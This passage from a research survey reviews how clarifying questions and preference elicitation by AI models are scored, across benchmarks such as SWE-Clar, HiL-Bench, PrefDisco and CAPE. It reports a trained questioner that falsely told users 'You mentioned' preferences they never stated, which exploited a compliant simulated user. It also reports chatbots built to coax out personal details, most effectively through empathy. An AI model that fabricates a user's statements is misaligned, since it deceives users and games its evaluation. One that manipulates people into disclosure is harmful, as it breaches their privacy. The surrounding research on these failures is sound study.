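If the reply raises the probability of the 2019 figure from 50% to 95%, the score is 0.93 bits. The question appears in both versions, so hints in its wording don't raise the score.

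A frozen copy of the model calculates these probabilities, so the scoring standard stays the same during training. When the model being trained scored its own questions instead, answer quality on a set of financial questions fell from 0.795 to 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model can't learn when to ask from this score, because it receives the score only after asking a question. CIGAsk therefore adds a reward of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking or for asking about a clear one.

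The trained version of Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous financial questions, but also on 26.0% of the clear ones. At this dataset's share of ambiguous questions, about 16%, around six in ten of the model's requests for clarification would have been unnecessary. Without the counterfactual score, the model questioned fewer clear requests (16.7%), but its answers after clarification were worse. The score thus made the questions more useful but did not make the model more selective. All results come from single training runs.

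### What each score needs to know

The scores differ in how much the tester must know before the conversation begins.

| Score | What the tester needs in advance | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EIG | The probability of each reading and of each reply | The cost of a mistake and of asking |
| Value minus cost | The same probabilities, the loss from each action under each reading, and the cost of asking | Nothing in principle, but every estimate can be wrong |
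| VagueBench's measures | The complete request, with a list of the hidden items | The user's effort and the relative importance of each item |
| Shift towards the goal | The user's true goal in writing | The cost of asking |
| CIGAsk | The correct answer and a label for whether the request is ambiguous | Differences in stakes, and requests with no single correct answer |

An assistant can estimate the first two during a real conversation. The other three require facts that only the user has at that point, so they suit tests and training but can't help the assistant choose a question live. The two scores based on probabilities also measure the gain from the reply actually received, so a lucky reply can make an ordinary question look good.

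### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Software projects offer a clearer measure of whether clarification helped, because a tester can run the finished program. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client without limit. It then builds the software without further contact, and a task counts as solved only if the software passes every test.

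The study appeared in October 2026 and tested nine recent models. GPT-6 Astra solved 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. GLM-5.3 Flash solved the fewest, at 39%. For two of the weaker models, the researchers also measured success in two other conditions: without questions, and with the full requirements provided.

| Model | No questions (% solved) | With questions (% solved) | Full requirements (% solved) |
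|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

The questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Both models faced the same tasks in all three conditions, so this is strong evidence that the questions helped. There is no such comparison for GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how many of its 33 failures came from missing information. GPT-6 Astra also helped create the tasks and tests, which may have given it an advantage.

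In a separate run, each agent was asked 512 questions about what the client wanted. It did not see these questions in the run where it wrote the software. Depending on the model, agents still gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. A test that counted only the information agents received would have missed these misunderstandings.

*SWE-Clar* instructed agents to clarify important details and didn't penalize questions, so it doesn't show whether agents know when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) leaves that decision to the agent. Each of its 300 tasks has three to five gaps or contradictions, and the agent can ask about them at any time. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

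| Model | Database queries, full information (%) | Database queries, agent decides (%) | Software changes, full information (%) | Software changes, agent decides (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

Part of the contrast with *SWE-Clar* may come from the tasks, which differ, or from the models, which date from early 2026 or before. Within this study, though, the drop is too large for weak programming skills to explain.

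The benchmark also scores the agent's questions. Precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. Ask-F1 combines the two with the same formula as the targeting score in Battleship. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps with 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. On database queries, GPT-5.4 resolved 22.7% of the gaps with a precision of 54.3%, so it mostly asked too little. Gemini resolved 59.2% with a precision of 35.6%, so its questions were more often irrelevant. Ask-F1 penalises irrelevant questions, but it weights every gap equally, regardless of how serious the resulting mistake would be.

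Many gaps became visible only after work began. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could read the description of a database task and inspect the database, but 11% when it could only read the description. A test that allows questions only at the start can therefore miss part of a model's skill at asking them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) isolates the effect of timing by giving agents the missing information at fixed points in a task, whether or not they ask for it.

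The wording of the instructions also affects how often agents ask questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on a mix of complete and shortened software problems. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none on 44% of the shortened problems. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, this fell to 18%, and the model asked questions on only 3% of the complete problems. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under either prompt.

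When the researchers required the models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information, measured by how much the replies changed a numerical representation of the task. But Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku solved 26.8%. As in Battleship, similar amounts of information led to different results, so a coding agent's success rate alone is not enough to judge its questions.

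## Measuring questions about a person's preferences

Many requests have no single correct reply, and so no equivalent of a software test, because the best reply depends on who is asking. For example, a physical therapist and a patient may both ask how to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail, while the patient wants a few plain steps, and neither is likely to say so at the start. Finding out what a person wants by asking them is called preference elicitation.

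### Scoring questions by later choices

The usual solution is to test whether a person's answers help to predict what that person does next. The person answers questions for a few minutes and then makes some new choices, such as which of two articles to read. A program or a model predicts these choices from the conversation. The score is the rise in the probability it gives to the choices the person actually made:

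gain = average of [P(choice | conversation) − P(choice | no conversation)]

If that probability averages 0.55 without the conversation and 0.70 with it, the gain is 0.15. A tester can also calculate the gain after every minute and add up the results, so that questions that get useful answers early score higher. The gain can only be large when people's preferences differ. If nine people in ten would pick the same article, the predictor does well without any questions.

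### How one answer can reveal several preferences

Preferences often go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations may also tend to want worked examples. Suppose an assistant is uncertain about four preferences, for detail, examples, technical terms and humour, and half of all users have each one. For 80% of users, the preference for examples matches the preference for detail, and the same is true of technical terms. Examples and terms are related only through detail, and humour is unrelated to the rest. The assistant asks about one preference and guesses the other three.

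| Question about | Detail right (%) | Examples right (%) | Terms right (%) | Humour right (%) | Average number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2.00 |
| Humour | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2.50 |
| Examples | 80 | 100 | 68 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Detail | 100 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 3.10 |

Every question in the table has two equally likely answers, so each has an EIG of 1 bit about the four preferences together. But the question about detail adds 1.1 correct guesses, while the question about humour adds only 0.5. Ranking the questions by their EIG about all four preferences would miss this difference.

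### GATE: letting GPT-4 interview people

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with real people. GPT-4 questioned participants for five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. In this approach, called GATE, GPT-4 either made up examples for people to judge, asked yes/no questions or asked open questions. Other participants wrote a short description of their preferences instead. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method.

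GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements of new cases. Its questions improved the predictions on all three topics compared with asking nothing, although for email addresses only the made-up examples produced a statistically significant gain. Yes/no questions did better than written descriptions on every topic, but the difference on the moral topic could be due to chance.

People generally found the questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and they found yes/no questions and examples easier. The participants were paid and had set the time aside, so their ratings don't show how a user who wants a quick reply would feel about five minutes of questions.

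Written descriptions also failed because people did not foresee their own judgements. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

### OPEN: adding calculated questions

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) also asks people about articles, but uses a program to choose the questions. In its system, OPEN, GPT-4 first lists ten features an article might have, such as whether it discusses science. The program maintains a probability distribution over how much weight the person gives each feature, and searches for the most informative comparison between two kinds of article, each with two of the ten features. GPT-4 then puts the comparison into ordinary words, with an invented example of each kind.

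This resembles the propose, score and select procedure described earlier, except that the program also generates the options. It predicts choices with a standard formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

Here u_A is the sum of the person's weights for the features of article A, and u_B is the same sum for article B. If u_A is one point higher than u_B, the person should choose A 73% of the time.

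About 40 people per condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between two *New York Times* articles in each of 15 pairs. When the program made the predictions, it did better with comparisons it had chosen itself than with comparisons GPT-4 had chosen. This is the fairest test of question choice because only the questions differed. Given the same answers, the program also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did, so part of OPEN's advantage came from how it used the answers.

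When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open questions led to far better results than either set of comparisons. OPEN did not use the richer replies that open questions get, so that its calculation would be possible. The complete system still scored highest, but the study covered only one topic.

People rated all the methods as about equally demanding. Some complained that GPT-4's open questions were repetitive. When people had to interpret the program's lists of features without GPT-4's wording, their answers were much less useful. Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices poorly. This supports scoring questions by people's later choices instead of their self-reports.

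Both studies used GPT-4, so their results on model ability are now mainly of historical interest, but their evidence about people's effort and self-knowledge is less outdated.

### PrefDisco: when asking makes the reply worse

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025. It used 100 problems from each of ten existing benchmarks, on subjects including competition maths, medicine and social reasoning. Language models generated 100 fictional users and set which features of a reply, such as empathy or technical terms, mattered to each user for a given problem. The model under test could question a simulated user for up to five turns. The user answered truthfully but volunteered nothing.

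A judge model then rated the reply from 1 to 5 on each feature that mattered to the user:

alignment = Σ weight × rating

The weights add up to 1. If a user gives empathy a weight of 0.7 and plain language 0.3, and the reply is rated 4 for empathy and 2 for plain language, its alignment is 3.4. To compare models, the researchers rescaled this score so that 0 is the score of the same model's generic reply and 100 is the score of its reply when given the user's full preferences. If those two replies score 3.0 and 4.5, a score of 3.4 becomes 27.

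The paper's best-known finding is that 29% of attempts at personalisation matched the person's preferences less well than a generic reply. That figure counts combinations of model and benchmark, 61 of 210 of which averaged below zero, so the share of individual conversations that went wrong could be higher or lower. Five models, including Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, never averaged below zero on any benchmark. No model scored above 41 on any benchmark, which is less than half of the possible improvement.

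Models asked only about 1.5 questions on average. Conversations with more questions tended to end in better-aligned replies, with a correlation of 0.45, but asking more did not help in every domain. When the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, alignment improved with more questions in social reasoning and got worse in maths and science.

Models also solved fewer problems when they adapted to the user. They solved 65.2% with generic replies, 61.8% when they saw the full preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask about them. About two-thirds of the drop therefore came from following the preferences, and the rest came from having to ask.

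The preferences are open to doubt. Three people checked which features were relevant in 20 of the cases, and the reported agreement with their majority view was 61.5%. Half of the features they checked were supposed to be relevant, so random guessing would give about 50% agreement.

### CAPE: knowing what tends to go together

Several of the same researchers then built CAPE, a system for this task. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. CAPE first uses a simple linear model of about 12,000 parameters to learn from other users' complete profiles how preferences correlate. It then asks a new user five questions, updates its estimate of their preferences after each answer, and predicts their whole profile, including preferences it never asked about. GPT-4.1 writes the reply from that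 prediction.

The test used four PrefDisco benchmarks, with 15 possible preferences per problem. Users cared about two to four of them on average. If a user cares about three, five questions chosen at random will find one of the three on average and miss all three about a quarter of the time.

The table uses the same kind of scale as PrefDisco, from 0 for a generic reply to 100 for a fully informed one. Llama 3.1 8B asked the questions in the first two rows. For the second row, the researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the final reply suited the user.

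| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

A reply written for the average user scored 75.5% without asking any questions. CAPE asked five questions and scored 80.8%, only about five points higher, while the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 68.5%, below the average-user reply. The paper emphasises the larger gap between CAPE and reinforcement learning. The prompted model's low score is also weak evidence about the quality of its questions, because the model had no data on what other users wanted.

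Bose and colleagues tested the parts of CAPE separately. When they removed the correlations between preferences, results stayed close to those for the average user, however many questions the system asked. When they kept the correlations but chose questions at random, CAPE's score fell by only 0.01 points on the judge's five-point scale, which is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Random choice needed six questions to match adaptive choice with five.

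Most of the benefit of asking therefore came from what CAPE could infer from an answer, and choosing questions carefully saved the user about one question. In the guessing games, by contrast, better selection often made a large difference. The choice of first question matters less when every answer reveals something about the other preferences. Bose and colleagues expect selection to matter more with fewer questions or a weaker model of the correlations.

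They also measured how often a system changes its next question when two users give different answers. CAPE did so in 39% to 62% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The model trained by reinforcement learning did so in 0% to 28%, and in maths it asked every user the same questions. Varying the questions doesn't necessarily make them useful, since another model, trained to collaborate with users in general, did so in 28% to 44% of cases but averaged only 23% on alignment.

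CAPE's correlations came from profiles that language models wrote. If models exaggerate how strongly preferences correlate, the method will work less well for real people.

### What simulated users can hide

Researchers can run thousands of conversations with simulated users, but a Questioner can learn to exploit these users. In one version of the experiment, Bose and colleagues trained a model with a cooperative simulated user that elaborated on its answers. The model learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned", followed by a preference that the user had never mentioned. The simulated user accepted these claims, so training did not correct the habit. In the conversation printed in the paper, four of the five answers revealed no clear preference, and the model never found either of the two things the user cared about.

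A real person would probably have objected, so the main CAPE experiments used a simulated user that answered briefly and added nothing. That removes one problem, but real users also change their minds, misunderstand questions and lose patience.

Tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often AI agents completed tasks with simulated users and with people in the United States. On the hardest tasks, agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On a group of moderate tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people. A tester therefore can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

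Simulated users can also change which method appears to work. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two methods that learn a person's writing style from their edits to summaries. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, both methods needed only one edit to beat a system that learned nothing. Among 30 people, only one of the methods improved over ten summaries, and everyone who used it seemed to be simply deleting sentences. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens after GPT-4o edited them and 88 after people did.

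The human results are weak evidence about the methods. Each group had only 8 to 13 people, and the researchers excluded more than half of those who finished the study because they didn't appear to have taken it seriously. The results are better evidence that simulated users and people edit differently.

Simulations also work better on some topics than on others. In the GATE study, GPT-4 imitated people's judgements well for articles and email addresses but not for moral questions. A tester can find such gaps by running the same experiment with people and with simulated versions of them. *PRISM-X* (2026) does this under two conditions. The simulated user either ranks conversations that the real person had, or holds its own conversations and ranks those. Comparing the two conditions helps separate errors in the simulated user's judgement from errors in how it converses.

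### Preferences that form during the conversation

All of these scores assume that the person already has a preference that the Questioner can discover. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) object in *Beyond expert users* that people often don't have one yet. Someone buying their first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole. They can't say what depth they want until somebody explains why it matters.

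Saracay and colleagues distinguish three kinds of product feature. For some, such as price, people can usually state a preference when asked. For others, such as neckline, they may need to see examples first, and for a third kind, such as fabric, they may need an explanation. The researchers tested this in June 2026 with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question or ask for examples or an explanation.

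Nobody answered all ten questions without help. People went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they asked for an explanation. The study counted any written preference as a success, but did not check whether people kept to that preference later or whether it predicted their choices.

The result matters for EIG because "I don't know" is a possible reply. Suppose two preferences are equally likely, and whether people can answer doesn't depend on which one they would hold. The question yields 1 bit if everyone can answer, 0 bits if nobody can, and 0.75 bits if an explanation enables 75% of people to answer. A test that allows only questions would miss the value of the explanation.

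The researchers also built a shopping benchmark called CoShop, with simulated customers who learn about features in these three ways. The model has five turns to talk to the customer, then searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The model succeeds if the customer picks the intended item. The table shows the results for 100 customers per category.

| Model | Clothes (%) | Films (%) | Books (%) |
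|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 46 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 35 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 15 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 23 | 8 |

Poor searching can't explain most of these failures, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it was given all the customer's preferences at the start. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with customers who could answer any question, but 27.7% with customers who needed examples and explanations for some features. All the models asked questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked.

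CoShop does not test the strongest form of the objection. Each simulated customer has an intended item from the start, so the preferences exist even though the customer can't yet state them. If people create their preferences during the conversation, there is no fixed Target, and an assistant may influence the preference it is supposed to discover.

A tester can look for such influence. In the GATE study, people who had talked to GPT-4 judged the new cases much as people who had written descriptions did. This is reassuring, but the study compared group averages, so shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out. Writing a description may also change preferences.

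Another reply is to make helping people form preferences part of the task. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models with simulated users whose wishes start vague and become more specific as the assistant shows them options. For example, a user may want "a unique tone" for an essay but realise only after reading an overly emotional draft that they want restraint. The training rewards the model for each new wish the user becomes able to express.

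Prompting alone had mixed results in this study. Llama 3.1 8B mostly asked questions the simulated users couldn't answer, and it uncovered fewer of their wishes than it did without the prompt. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options and generally uncovered more. In a separate test with 75 people, the trained models increased satisfaction and reduced the time writing tasks took.

A user's satisfaction doesn't show whether an assistant discovered a preference or created it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over users who begin with no direction, a case their simulation does not cover. A tester could study this influence by randomly varying which options people see first, then checking days later whether the groups' choices still differ.

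### What models tend to ask about

Even when a person's preferences are stable, someone has to decide which ones are worth asking about. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who can ask a candidate either whether they would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Both questions may yield 1 bit, but only the first is likely to matter. In an open-ended interview, there may be no single decision to use in valuing the answers, so the model's own leanings have more influence.

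In October 2026, De Lima and Yang compared these leanings in 11 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model 142 arguments about controversial subjects and asked whether each argument was worth pursuing in a conversation about each of 71 topics. The score was the probability the model gave to "Yes". For most pairs of models, the correlation between scores was only 0.20 to 0.60.

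These differences added up over a simulated interview of 100 steps. At each step, the model scored seven views that the person might hold, and a program pursued the one with the highest score. The interviews covered an average of 23 topics with Phi-4-mini, 45 with Qwen2.5-14B and 33 with random choice. The choice of model may therefore affect whether an assistant learns a little about many subjects or more about a few.

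The researchers deliberately left out much of a real interview. The models wrote no questions, and the simulated person confirmed half of the views at random. This design isolates the models' leanings, but it doesn't show which model would learn the most useful information about a real person.

Instructions can change some of these leanings. When told that repeated information was less valuable, Qwen2.5-14B gave views closely resembling ones already confirmed an average score of 0.26 if it could see the earlier replies and 0.82 if it could not. With a neutral prompt, the scores were 0.89 and 0.90. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B hardly responded to the instruction. Developers can therefore tell a model what is worth learning, but testers have to check that it complies. They should also report which topics it covered and how much it learned about them.

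### The privacy cost of efficient questions

Correlations let an assistant infer things that a person never said. In the example with four preferences, an answer about detail let the assistant guess the preference for technical terms with 80% accuracy. The same calculation works if the inferred fact is a health condition or a political view. Asking fewer questions saves the user time, but it doesn't necessarily protect their privacy, because the most efficient question may also reveal the most about them.

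Models can already infer a lot about a person from ordinary conversation. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model inferred an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations, and that 76.5% of its first guesses were correct. These rates may differ for real conversations.

An assistant can also ask questions to get information that benefits someone other than the user. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to different chatbots. Chatbots that the researchers had instructed to seek personal details obtained significantly more of them than ordinary chatbots did. An empathetic approach was the most effective, and people saw little more risk in it than in talking to an ordinary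 chatbot. Users' comfort is therefore a poor measure of whether questions are appropriate.

One reply is that many people accept the exchange when the benefit is large enough. In *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (2014), for each attribute surveyed, a majority of participants said they would share it if doing so doubled a search engine's performance. Some of these majorities were small, such as the 52.6% who would reveal whether they had children. The benefit was also hypothetical, and agreeing to share one fact is different from agreeing to everything a model can infer from it.

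*Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (2025) proposes that an assistant also learn how much a person is willing to reveal. It recommends asking only the most informative questions about privacy, since constant negotiation would tire people. Bose and colleagues suggest telling users when a reply relies on inferred preferences and letting them correct mistakes. They also point out that CAPE can infer preferences on the user's device, although it still needs complete profiles from other people to learn the correlations.

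A tester can include privacy in the score by choosing attributes of the person that the task doesn't require and measuring how much better a model can guess them after the conversation. If the answers to two sets of questions predict a person's choices equally well, the set that reveals less about everything else is better.
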